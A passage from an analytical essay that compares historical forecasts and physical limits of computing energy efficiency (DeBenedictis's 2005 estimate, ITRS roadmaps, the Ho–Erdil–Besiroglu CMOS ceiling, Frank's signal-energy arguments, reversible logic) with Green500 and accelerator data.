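| AMD MI300X (2023) | 163 | 750 W | 1,000 | 163 petaFLOP/s |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 | 1,400 W | 536 | 42 petaFLOP/s |

All three exceed 32 petaFLOP/s, but none reaches 200. The MI300X comes close only if we use its theoretical peak of 163 teraFLOP/s, which is for special units that multiply matrices. AMD quotes half as much for ordinary FP64 arithmetic, which would lower the total to 82 petaFLOP/s.

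Two megawatts of Kairos deliver 147 petaFLOP/s, mainly because a larger share of a modern machine's power reaches the chips. Only 37.5% of Red Storm's power did, and DeBenedictis assumed that this share would stay about the same, which would leave 750 kilowatts for the chips in a 2-megawatt machine. H100s, the same generation of graphics processor as those in Kairos, have a peak of only 72 petaFLOP/s at that power. To reach 147 petaFLOP/s, a machine needs at least 2,200 H100-class processors, which would draw 1.5 megawatts at their rated power, twice his allowance. The real split depends on how hard the operators drive the chips, but water has replaced many of the fans, and each chip now does so much work that a machine needs far fewer of the parts around it.

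Scores on the wall test therefore reflect better packaging as well as better chips, whereas the chip test holds packaging at the 2005 level. Both tests are reasonable, but their scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

The same goes for peak and HPL speeds. DeBenedictis based the levels of 8 and 32 petaFLOP/s on Red Storm's peak of 40 teraFLOP/s. His ceiling of 200 is also closer to a peak, because it counts the operations that the available energy allows and assumes that processors never wait for data. The Green500 uses HPL. Since HPL speed can't exceed peak speed, a machine that passes one of his levels on HPL must also pass it on peak, but a machine that falls short on HPL might still pass on peak.

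Combining a machine's theoretical peak speed with power measured during an HPL run can distort the result. El Capitan's HPL speed, scaled to 2 megawatts, is 122 petaFLOP/s. Using its theoretical peak with the same power reading raises the figure to 190, almost at the ceiling, but nobody has run El Capitan at its peak, and the power was measured during a run at 64% of it. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives Lux's HPL speed as 221 petaFLOP/s, which is 70% of the 317 that AMD's specifications imply.

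### A quantity that designers have stopped maximising

The newest accelerator in the chip table does worst. Between the MI300X and the MI355X, AMD halved the FP64 speed of the matrix units and nearly doubled the rated power. Nvidia cut FP64 speed much further with the B300 of 2025, which it rates at about 1.3 teraFLOP/s, a fiftieth of the H100's speed. A machine with 750 kilowatts of B300s would have a peak below 1 petaFLOP/s, short of the level that DeBenedictis expected for 2016.

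AI customers want short number formats, so chipmakers use the circuitry for those instead of FP64. Roach gives Lux 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4 from a little over 4,000 MI355X chips. At that rate, 750 kilowatts of these chips would peak at about 5.3 exaFLOP/s, more than the 4 exaFLOP/s that DeBenedictis thought industry could reach with custom logic. His estimate was for FP64, though, so this doesn't refute it.

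The HPL-MxP benchmark, which allows short number formats, gives another measure of the shift. According to IT-Online, LineShine runs it 3.6 times as fast as ordinary HPL, El Capitan 9.2 times and SoftBank's CHIE-4 24.4 times. A high ratio suggests that the design devotes little silicon to FP64.

So the plateau since 2022 is poor evidence that transistors are near their limit. Chipmakers could probably build a more efficient FP64 processor than any now on the Green500 if enough customers wanted one. The 200 petaFLOP/s ceiling is a claim about what ordinary transistors could do, and it may go untested for lack of demand.

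### Large errors that nearly cancelled

Since late 2017, the performance of the most efficient machines has been within the range of 32 to 200 petaFLOP/s that DeBenedictis left open. The overall estimate looks good given that the fastest machines had not reached 1 petaFLOP/s when it was made, but its individual factors were much less accurate.

DeBenedictis's ceiling assumes gates that use 70 kT per operation, or 280 kT with a fourfold manufacturing margin. Kairos uses 13.6 picojoules per FP64 operation, about 3.3 billion kT. If only 1 joule in 125 went into floating-point logic, as in his microprocessors, and that logic needed 20,000 gate operations, each gate operation would use about 1,300 kT. Transistors almost certainly need more than that. In 2014 DeBenedictis told Muehlhauser that he expected about 10,000 kT, including wiring, within ten years.

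If he was right about the 10,000, gates would use 36 times as much energy as his ceiling allows. The 20,000 gate operations would account for 1/16 of the energy that Kairos draws at the wall, compared with 1/333 in the 2005 chart when the power lost before the chips is included. The overhead would therefore be about 20 times smaller than he assumed, which would offset most of his error about gate energy.

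The exact split is uncertain because this calculation depends on a forecast of gate energy and on his unmeasured figure of 20,000. I am still fairly confident that the efficiency came mainly from using less energy for everything other than the arithmetic.

Designers did this with wide cores, which finish many operations per clock cycle, as in LineShine. The successor to Red Storm that DeBenedictis sketched in 2004 had 200,000 processors at 20 gigahertz, each finishing two operations per cycle. A two-megawatt portion of LineShine would contain about 650,000 cores at only 1.55 gigahertz, but each can finish 128 operations per cycle. Together they would deliver 13 times the speed he projected. A core has to fetch and decode an instruction whether it triggers two operations or 128, so wide cores do far more arithmetic for each instruction they handle.

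Graphics processors apply the same principle to thousands of small arithmetic units, but lose some flexibility as a result. *Moore's Law*, a set of lecture slides (DeBenedictis, 2010), gives the combination of an ordinary processor and a graphics processor as the example of how to compute faster when there isn't enough power to run every transistor at once. The chip switches on whichever part does the current task most efficiently.

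Graphics processors don't fit clearly in either column of his chart. Programmers write for them in versions of C++ and Fortran, which was his criterion for the microprocessor column, but the hardware has much less overhead than his microprocessors. On a logarithmic scale, Kairos's 147 petaFLOP/s is about a third of the way from his industry-based figure for microprocessors (32 petaFLOP/s) to the one for custom logic (4 exaFLOP/s).

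Some of this gain was already commercially available when he wrote. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which used many slow, simple processors, delivered about 0.2 gigaFLOP/s per watt, ten times as much as Red Storm. But he started the upward path from Red Storm, so the 8 and 32 petaFLOP/s levels were projected from a less efficient machine.

The factor of 100 for smaller transistors was the step that failed most clearly. It assumed that signal energy would fall to 1,000 kT by 2016, but the slides by DeBenedictis and Camp show that this was the energy of a single transistor. A gate contains several transistors and also has to charge the wires to the next gates. By 2010 DeBenedictis was listing 2,500 kT for a transistor at 22 nanometres but 120,000 kT for a gate that drives four others. In a 2014 interview he attributed 75% to 90% of the energy to wires. He was unsure of the total, giving about 50,000 kT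 for a typical gate but saying that some may use a million.

His last factor assumed that devices would become four times better after 2016. The leading efficiency rose 7.7 times between the 2016 and 2025 lists, but that gain includes matrix units and better packaging as well as better transistors, so it doesn't show how good his guess about devices was.

### What became of 22 nanometres in 2016

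The roadmap's date for 22 nanometres was 2016 in both the 2001 edition, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, and the 2005 edition, according to a Japanese summary by JEITA, the country's electronics industry association. The meaning of "22 nanometres" was less clear. In ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), it is the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. For a processor in 2016, that document lists a half-pitch of 27 nanometres for the lowest layer of wiring and a transistor gate length of 9 nanometres.

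Companies were already using such labels differently. In 2003, several had announced "90 nanometre" processors with a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nanometres. The committee asked the manufacturers and learned that they were averaging the half-pitch with the printed gate length, so it put "hp" in front of its own labels, as in hp22. The companies did not change theirs, and by 2012 Intel was selling "22 nanometre" processors.

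Measured by physical dimensions, the industry roughly met the roadmap's target for wire spacing but fell well behind on transistor gate length. Intel's "14 nanometre" process, in production from 2014, had a half-pitch of 26 nanometres on its tightest wiring layer. Its gates were about 20 nanometres long, more than twice the target of 9. Comparing process names alone would wrongly put the industry four years ahead of the roadmap.

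Earlier roadmaps had erred in the other direction, underestimating how quickly features would shrink. The 1994 edition expected features to shrink by 30% every three years, but the industry achieved this every two years. The 2003 committee knew this but still projected a three-year cycle through 2018.

### Voltage and leakage

Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so a chip that runs above its voltage target uses disproportionately more energy. In his 2010 slides, DeBenedictis recalled that engineers in the 1970s, when he was a student, expected supply voltages to fall to about 0.13 volts. The target in the 2001 roadmap was 0.4 to 0.5 volts. By 2009 the forecasts were much higher.

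In 2014 he estimated that lowering the voltage to 0.3 volts would cut energy use by a factor of ten, which implies that chips were then running at about 0.95 volts. Processors of 2004 typically used between 1.2 and 1.5 volts, so the drop cut energy use by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5, close to the factor of two on his chart. But a chip at 0.95 volts uses about 4.5 times as much energy per switching event as one at the 2001 target of 0.45 volts, which accounts for a good part of the missing improvement in gate energy.

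Supply voltage stalled because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and designers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too or accept a slower chip. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, and most real transistors need only a slightly larger cut for the same increase. A modest cut in supply voltage can therefore add more leakage power than it saves in switching power.

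In roadmap projections from the early 2000s, leakage overtook switching as the main use of power once features shrank below about 65 nanometres. DeBenedictis noted that the spreadsheet behind the performance targets did not cover leakage power. The forecasts of speed and leakage therefore rested, to some extent, on different assumptions.

Two changes to the transistor limited leakage. In 2007 Intel replaced the thin insulating layer beneath the gate, which was letting current through, with a thicker layer of a different material. A talk by the Intel engineer Stefan Rusu compares gate leakage before and after this change. The second change was the FinFET, which Intel put into production in 2011 and other manufacturers adopted a few years later. In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. This lets the gate shut off the channel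 more completely, so designers can use a lower threshold voltage for the same leakage. Intel claimed that its first FinFETs could match the speed of its previous transistors at less than half the power.

FinFETs made it practical to keep adding transistors, which the wide processors and accelerators of the next decade needed, but voltage still fell more slowly than it once had. The forecast that leakage would dominate was a reasonable projection for the flat transistors of the time. It proved wrong because engineers changed the transistor's design, partly in response to such warnings.

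### Clock rates

The record on clock rates is much worse. DeBenedictis compared three editions of the roadmap for Muehlhauser. The figures are for different years, so they are easy to mix up.

| Source | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 edition | 22.9 GHz | no value | 33.4 GHz |
| 2005 edition | | 28.4 GHz | |
| 2007 edition | | 7.91 GHz | |
| Processors on sale | | 4.0 GHz | |

The 2003 edition gives no value for 2014, but a smooth curve between its neighbouring values gives about 27.7 gigahertz. Compared with the actual figure of 4.0 gigahertz, the 2003 and 2005 editions were too high by a factor of about seven, and the 2007 edition by a factor of two. The 4.0 gigahertz figure came from a retail price-comparison site and represents the fastest desktop chips. Supercomputer processors were usually slower, so the overestimate was larger for them.

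The roadmap had been accurate over short periods. The 1999 edition forecast a clock rate of 3.5 gigahertz for 2004, according to the trade publication Design & Reuse (2001), and the 2001 edition forecast 4.0 gigahertz, according to Kahng's slides. Intel's fastest processor reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, after which clock rates stopped rising. Between the two editions, the committee had raised its forecast for 2005 from 4.15 to 5.17 gigahertz. In July 2005 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, in *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), called the proposed new roadmap "significantly more aggressive" than earlier versions on several measures of scaling.

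The 2007 edition of the roadmap cut its forecast for long-term growth in clock rate from 17% a year to about 8%, to keep chips below 200 watts. DeBenedictis thinks customers forced the change by refusing hotter processors. Muehlhauser objected that the industry had seen the power problem coming for years and had discussed it in the roadmap reports. Both can be true, since the design chapters of earlier editions warned that clock rates could not keep doubling with each generation, while the headline tables still projected steep growth.

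More detailed modelling did not guarantee a better forecast. In 2000 Vikas Agarwal and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin took roadmap values, added signal delays in wires and simulated future processors running standard programs. According to DeBenedictis, they predicted that single-processor performance would grow by 12% a year, but it grew by about 30% a year over the following years because manufacturers let chips use more power than the study had assumed. When manufacturers could no longer raise power, they turned to multiple cores, so the study was still right that the old approach was running out.

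The error also spread to people who did not work on the roadmap. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists measured prices and speeds up to 1999 and roadmap projections from 2001 to 2016. The chart shows them as one continuous trend, although more than a third of its span consists of the committee's projections.

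### How much authority the roadmap deserved

DeBenedictis's chart credits two steps to the "ITRS committee of experts". Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues counted 839 contributors to the 2001 edition, who were trying to agree on what research the industry would need over the next 15 years rather than predict what it would sell. ITRS's *2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) opens with a notice that it is for technology assessment only and disregards the commercial considerations behind individual products, but clock rate turned out to depend heavily on those considerations.

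Readers should also have trusted the numbers less because of the colour code. The experts had agreed that the industry needed to reach the red values to stay on the curve, which is little evidence that anyone could reach them. Nearly every value that DeBenedictis used was red, so the colours could not help him tell the targets that the industry would meet, such as wire spacing, from those it would miss, such as gate length.

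His expectation that money would close the gaps is a version of the usual argument that the roadmap was self-fulfilling, which has some merit. Chan, Kahng and colleagues explain in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* that the roadmap's model of a processor determines the requirements for transistors, patterning, wiring and testing across the supplier industries. Lithography companies have to start work on machines years before their customers need them, and with a shared date they know when to be ready. If every supplier works to the same date, they are more likely to meet it.

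However, the 2003 committee observed that competition quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete, because companies treated its values as targets to reach "ahead of schedule to secure industry leadership". If so, publishing a date could make it wrong by encouraging companies to beat it.

Neither effect could make the clock-rate forecast come true. Suppliers can coordinate on wire spacing because they control the tools and materials involved, but coordination cannot make a 28-gigahertz processor run cool enough for customers to want it. DeBenedictis concluded in 2010 that the roadmap's values are valid only if the innovations behind them arrive on time. It is therefore best for an estimator to treat a roadmap value as conditional on those innovations rather than as evidence that they will arrive.

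The ITRS ended with its 2015 edition, which predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in the early 2020s and that chips would gain density by stacking layers instead. The IRDS, run by the engineering society IEEE, replaced it in 2016. Its early editions contain forecasts up to the early 2030s, so most of their long-range values are for years still to come.

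## How firm the physical ceilings are

A published physical limit on computing depends on assumptions about what people will build as well as on thermodynamics. Thermodynamics will not change, but several well-known limits failed because of those assumptions. A physical limit is therefore not necessarily a safer starting point for derating than a roadmap.

### Limits on transistor size

Wallmark and Marcus (1961), in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, concluded that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". The two, who worked at the American electronics company RCA, considered a computer of 100,000 components that should run for a month between failures. A very small device contains so few impurity atoms that their number varies noticeably from one device to the next, and a cosmic ray can upset or damage it.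 Heat and the resolution of manufacturing methods also impose limits. They estimated a maximum of about 10¹⁰ components per cubic inch. Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, put the smallest nonredundant device, one that has to work because no spare can take over, at a cube about 10 micrometres on a side.

IBM's memory chips had a minimum dimension of 5 micrometres around 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, but that is the smallest feature rather than a whole device, so the comparison with the "ultimate" manufacturing resolution proposed in 1962 is ambiguous. Modern chips have clearly passed that limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for Nvidia's H100 that put its 80 billion transistors about 100 nanometres apart. That is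 a hundredth of the 1962 limit, in a chip with 800,000 times as many components.

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, specified more carefully what their limit applied to. In the transistors they studied, a gate controls the current between two terminals, the source and the drain. Each terminal is surrounded by a zone with no mobile charge, and if the two zones meet, current flows regardless of the gate. The channel between the terminals must therefore be at least as long as the two zones combined. Adding impurities to the silicon shrinks the zones, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor on, and eventually the oxide layer under the gate breaks down. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half the field at which they expected breakdown, and called this choice arbitrary.

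Their shortest channel was 0.4 micrometres at 2 volts and 0.15 micrometres (150 nanometres) at 0.7 volts. They did not go to lower voltages because the oxide would have to be thinner than 5 nanometres, and electrons would tunnel through it. With no margin, the bound was about 0.02 micrometres. Carver Mead later told Courtland in *Q&A* that 150 nanometres was about two orders of magnitude smaller than anybody had thought possible, so the paper was an argument for optimism at the time.

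Hoeneisen and Mead's estimate was still too pessimistic. In a talk, Theis (2005) showed an IBM transistor in manufacturing with a 35-nanometre gate and a laboratory device from 2002 with a 6-nanometre gate. The laboratory device used a film of silicon only 7 nanometres thick, whereas Hoeneisen and Mead considered only flat transistors on a silicon base, insulated with silicon dioxide. They also expected at most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre, but the H100 has about 10¹⁰.

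In 1998, the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr set the next limit in *MOS Scaling*. They put the shortest useful gate at 0.10 micrometres and expected the industry to reach it in 2002. Their thinnest oxide was 1.6 nanometres, a third of Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum. The physics of tunnelling was the same, but the Intel engineers accepted as much leakage through the gate as the transistor already had when switched off. The "fundamental" limit therefore depended partly on how much leakage engineers would accept.

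The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* also gives a minimum of about 100 nanometres, for the channel rather than the gate. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates depend on how thin an oxide can be before it leaks. Thompson and colleagues identified a different insulator material as a way around the limit, and Intel adopted one in 2007. But 35-nanometre gates were already in production in 2005, so the limit failed while gates still used the oxide it assumed, probably because manufacturers accepted more leakage.

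### Loose and tight limits

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed dozens of such limits and asked how closely hardware could approach each one. He calls a limit loose if it is far from anything achievable, and tight otherwise. Some bounds derived from the basic constants of physics are so loose that they would let Moore's law run for another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's own estimate at the time was 10 to 20 years.

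Engineers can also get past a limit that looked tight. Chipmakers print patterns with light, and diffraction normally stops a lens from focusing light to a spot smaller than the wavelength divided by about 2.8, which is 69 nanometres for the 193-nanometre lasers they were using. Engineers used the same lasers for the 45-nanometre to 14-nanometre generations by distorting the patterns on the masks so that the blurred image came out right. Diffraction still happens, but the limit rested on the assumption that the mask must look like the image.

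The best example of a tight limit in Markov's review concerns parallel computing. Suppose a calculation takes T steps on one processor, and someone spreads it over any number of processors on a flat surface. Signals travel at a finite speed, so after t steps the answer can depend only on processors within a distance proportional to t. There are about t² of these, and each has done at most t steps, for a total of at most about t³. The parallel version therefore needs at least about the cube root of T steps, or the fourth root in three dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million-step calculation takes at least 100 steps on a flat chip and 32 in a solid block. The argument doesn't depend on how transistors work, so better transistors don't get around the limit.

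The Landauer limit is one of the looser ceilings. Modern chips use far more energy than kT ln 2 per operation, so the limit does not constrain them in practice. Wires account for a good part of the difference. Irreversible logic cannot beat the limit, but an estimate that starts from it gets nearly all its useful information from the derating steps, which adjust for practical losses.

### A ceiling with a range attached

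Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the forecasting organisation Epoch and at MIT, tried to produce a tighter ceiling for AI hardware. They aimed to estimate, to within an order of magnitude, the most FP4 operations per joule that a CMOS processor could ever do. They chose FP4 because shorter number formats need less energy per operation, which gives a higher ceiling.

The energy per operation is the sum of two terms:

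- E(transistors) = Q × N, where Q is the heat lost each time a transistor switches and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation;
- E(wires) = C × L × N × V², where C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L the average length of wire charged per switch, N the number of wires charged, and V the supply voltage.

Ho and colleagues assume that each switching transistor charges at least one wire, so N has the same range in both terms.

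| Quantity | Range | Basis for the favourable end | Basis for the unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Lowest earlier estimate | Slightly above the highest earlier estimate |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | Bare 4-bit multiplier, a tenth of it active | Ten times the multiplier, all of it active |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | Tenfold improvement | Present value |
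| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the smallest conceivable transistor | Five times the gate spacing the IRDS projects for 2037 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Below the 0.2 V at which test circuits use least energy | IRDS projection |

The switch count comes from a published circuit for multiplying two 4-bit integers. The circuit has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. This is trimmed to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can usbe smaller than the sum of its parts. About 10% of the transistors in a practical chip switch in any one cycle, which gives 30 switches. The other end of the range comes from dividing the H100's transistors by the FP16 operations it completes per clock cycle, which gives 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of those transistors serve FP16, the count is about ten times what a bare FP16 multiplier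 should need.

The estimates left out leakage power. At the leakage rates typical of older, flat transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. At a rate measured for FinFETs, they would leak about 0.01 watts in total.

The transistor term alone allows between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. The ranges in the table give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for the wires. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which must be an error, because its text elsewhere gives roughly 10¹⁹ for the most favourable case.

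Ho and colleagues combined the ranges using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every quantity and calculates the energy. The draws are log-uniform, so N, for instance, is as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. The researchers treated N as independent of the other quantities but suspected that capacitance, wire length and voltage might be correlated in some way they could not specify. They therefore drew a random correlation strength each time and reversed the direction of the correlation in half the draws. They call the method ad hoc, but ignoring possible correlations would have made the result look more certain than it was.

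The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Setting every quantity to the middle of its range gives 9 × 10¹⁵, about twice as much. The sampled result is lower because in most draws one of the two terms is high, and the larger term makes up most of the sum.

### From the ceiling to 207 times the H100

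The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the comparison requires converting between formats. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the circuitry of a multiplier does. On that assumption, an FP16 operation uses (16/4)² = 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one.

- The H100 does about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule.
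- The ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ / 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule.
- The ratio is about 207.

They read this as a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving after another 207-fold gain. The range within one standard deviation is 41 to about 1,040 times the H100's efficiency. They also cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the FP32 efficiency of graphics processors. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes about 21 years, a 41-fold gain 14 years and a 1,040-fold gain 27 years. If the trend continues, an error of one standard deviation in the ceiling therefore moves the date by only six or seven years. The FP64 efficiency of recent supercomputers has stalled, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will continue in every format.

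Newer accelerators have an FP4 mode, so they can be compared directly with the ceiling. The FP4 speed Roach gives for Lux, divided by the rated power of its 2025 MI355X accelerators, is about 7 × 10¹² operations per joule. The ceiling is about 660 times higher.

The MI355X therefore appears to be further from the ceiling than the H100, even though it is three years newer, because the conversion assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Under that assumption, the H100's circuitry would be equivalent to 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, three times the MI355X's figure. But Lux runs FP4 only twice as fast as FP8, while the square rule predicts four times. Much of the shortfall is probably because moving a number takes energy in proportion to its length, not the square of its length. For FP4 work, 660 is the better estimate of the distance to the ceiling, though it is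 a comparison with a theoretical peak.

Part of that gap may be impossible to close. The wire term covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, so it leaves out the energy of reading memory. At the ceiling, an operation uses about 0.2 femtojoules. Reading one bit from external memory uses about 5 picojoules in the paper's table of present-day energies, as much as 23,000 such operations. Unless memory improved enormously or programs reused each bit thousands of times, reading memory would use nearly all the power.

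The favourable end of the voltage range is doubtful as well. Frank (2005), in *The Future of Computing*, notes that the ratio of a transistor's "on" current to its "off" current must be less than e^(qV/kT), where q is the charge of an electron, whatever the transistor is made of. At 0.1 volts and room temperature, the ratio is at most 48. If a transistor at that voltage leaked as little as Ho and colleagues assume for the best future devices, its "on" current would need about 170 nanoseconds to charge even the shortest wire in the model, while a clock cycle of the H100 lasts about half a nanosecond. A faster chip would leak far more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage at low voltage needs better treatment. They also cite another analysis that supports a practical minimum of at least 0.5 volts, and using 0.5 volts in the middle-of-range calculation lowers the ceiling by a factor of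 2.6.

The ceiling is within a factor of two of the one DeBenedictis estimated for custom logic 18 years earlier, in 2005. Under the square rule, an FP64 operation uses 256 times as much energy as an FP4 one, so 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule becomes 1.8 × 10¹³ FP64 operations per joule. His ceiling, 25 exaFLOP/s from 750 kilowatts, is 3.3 × 10¹³. The two estimates aren't independent, however, because both multiply the energy of a switch operating barely above thermal noise by the size of a multiplier, and both would be wrong if such a switch were impossible.

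### The 2005 estimate that nobody could score

Ho and colleagues complain that earlier estimates often lacked clear methods and uncertainty ranges. Their example is a prediction that "current" technology in 2005 could reach at most about 10 gigaFLOP/s per watt in FP64. Because the prediction had no uncertainty range, they could not tell whether later graphics processors were consistent with it.

This estimate comes from Frank (2005), in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, not from DeBenedictis. In his derivation, a signal needs about 40 kT, or 1 electronvolt, to be reliable against thermal noise. Frank argues that this applies to every electron in the signal, because each one can leak away separately. The smallest logic signals of 2005 used about 10,000 electrons, so each signal carried about 10,000 electronvolts, or roughly 1 femtojoule. One watt therefore supports 10¹⁵ logic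 operations per second, which gives 10 gigaFLOP/s at about 100,000 logic operations per FP64 operation.

Frank's ceiling of 10 gigaFLOP/s per watt assumed 2005 transistors, so the Green500 leaders that passed it in 2017 did not refute it. Machines of its own time were well below it, with Blue Gene/L delivering about 0.2 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Frank should still have given a range, because his slides from 2004, less than a year earlier, assumed 0.1 femtojoules per switching event, which gives 100 gigaFLOP/s per watt, ten times his later figure.

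Frank estimated that cutting the signal to 100 electrons would raise efficiency a hundredfold, which would take until 2015 on past trends. Cutting it to a single electron would raise efficiency another hundredfold by 2025. These steps correspond to 1 and 100 teraFLOP/s per watt. The most efficient supercomputers reached 0.009 teraFLOP/s per watt in late 2016 and 0.073 in late 2025. Frank was describing ideal arithmetic with no overheads, and he meant the dates as the latest at which conventional logic would plateau if progress continued at historical rates, which it did not.

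The 2023 ceiling comes with a range, which makes it easier to criticise but not much easier to test against real hardware. A chip that exceeded the ceiling several times over would count against it. But if efficiency stalls at 20 times the H100's, the cause could be physics or a lack of customers, as with FP64.

### One electron or a hundred

The disagreement over how many electrons a signal needs affects the ceiling more than any other. Ho and colleagues use a range for heat per switch centered on 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 1 electronvolt. That is Frank's figure for a one-electron signal, and they list his paper among the sources for the range. But Frank thought that reaching one electron would most likely mean abandoning conventional transistors, which he thought could not work with much less than about 100. The 2023 paper is explicitly about CMOS, which uses conventional transistors.

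If 100 electrons each lose 1 electronvolt and the other quantities stay in the middle of their ranges, the ceiling drops to about 2 × 10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule. By the paper's conversion, that is only 9 times the H100's efficiency. According to 2023 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank had worked on reversible computing for years, conventional CMOS is "only ~10× away" from its ultimate limits in low-level energy efficiency. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

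Frank's floor could be too high. He chose the figure of 100 electrons by judgement rather than deriving it, and an electron loses energy in proportion to the supply voltage, not the height of the barrier that holds it in place. At 0.2 volts, 100 electrons together lose about 20 electronvolts, which puts the ceiling at about 43 times the H100. There is also reason to be wary of using "ten times away" to predict when hardware will reach the limit. In 2004 Frank already thought that the practical limit might be only about an order of magnitude better than the technology of the day. The later figure refers to an ultimate limit, so both estimates can be true, but the estimated gap did not visibly shrink in 19 years.

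A working circuit also needs more than a signal of few electrons. DeBenedictis's figure of 50,000 kT for a gate with typical wiring is more than ten times Frank's minimum of 100 electronvolts, or roughly 4,000 kT. Even if engineers made transistors nearly perfect, charging the wires might still use most of the energy.

### Getting the energy back

All these ceilings assume that a chip throws away the energy of a signal once it has used it. Frank calls this assumption the one loophole in the argument. A conventional chip clears a 1 by connecting the wire to ground. It could instead connect the wire to a supply that starts at the same voltage and falls slowly to zero. If a charge Q flows through a resistance R over a time t, the current is Q/t and the heat is

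E = (Q/t)² × R × t = Q²R/t.

Doubling the time taken to ramp a wire's voltage halves the heat, and there is no lower bound on that heat. A ramp lasting 100 times the circuit's natural response time, RC (its resistance times the wire's capacitance), loses about a fiftieth of the energy that a conventional discharge would. The rest of the wire's stored energy returns to the power supply, much as a hybrid car recovers energy when it brakes.

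If the logic erases bits, the Landauer limit caps energy recovery at about 98% for 40 kT signals. To recover more, designers must use reversible logic and track where all the energy goes. Most designs return the energy to an oscillator that powers the circuit, but information that leaks into the oscillator degrades it and turns into heat.

Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs and say their ceiling holds only while the industry stays with irreversible logic. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the ceiling applies to only one way of building computers.

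Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips, because wires and the repeaters that boost their signals use 30% to 60% of the total. Even if the logic used no energy, total consumption would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. This is a good argument against putting a reversible arithmetic unit into an otherwise conventional chip, but it's weaker against a chip that also charges its wires slowly, since the energy lost in charging, Q²R/t, falls with longer charging times in wires as well as gates.

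Experimenters have shown that very low losses are possible. In the 2014 interview, DeBenedictis told Muehlhauser about a superconducting circuit in New York that was running below kT and might soon demonstrate logic. He thought a rigorous measurement would refute every theory of an unavoidable limit. Markov wrote the same year that superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin lost less than the Landauer threshold, but that they apparently failed to scale and were no more practical than refrigerated CMOS.

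No reversible computing product competes commercially yet, and every accelerator compared with DeBenedictis's ceiling discards its signal energy. In 2005, Frank attributed the lack of progress to engineering that was much harder than most theorists imagined and to the plentiful room conventional chips still had to improve. He thought that room was about to run out. In a talk that October, *The Reversible Computing Question*, Frank (2005) was still asking whether anyone could ever build competitive reversible machines.

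A third reason may be that a chip costs much more than the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Slow charging saves energy but takes more time. At those prices, a reversible chip that cost the same, used no electricity and ran at half the speed would make each operation about 80% more expensive.

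## A whole machine designed on paper: the 2008 exascale study and Frontier

Estimators can also reach an achievable figure by designing a complete hypothetical machine, estimating the power each part would draw, and adding it all up, rather than dividing down from an ideal. An error in one estimate affects a sum less than it affects a chain of factors like DeBenedictis's. Misjudging the power of one small memory by a factor of two, for example, shifts the total by only a few per cent. Omissions are still dangerous, because the total excludes the power drawn by any part the designer overlooked.

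The best documented example is a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led a group of 22 people from universities, government and companies such as Intel, IBM and Cray. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the group's 2008 report in full. DARPA wanted to know whether computers could become 1,000 times as capable as petascale machines by 2015. Kogge noted in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this schedule allowed half the time the previous thousandfold gain had taken.

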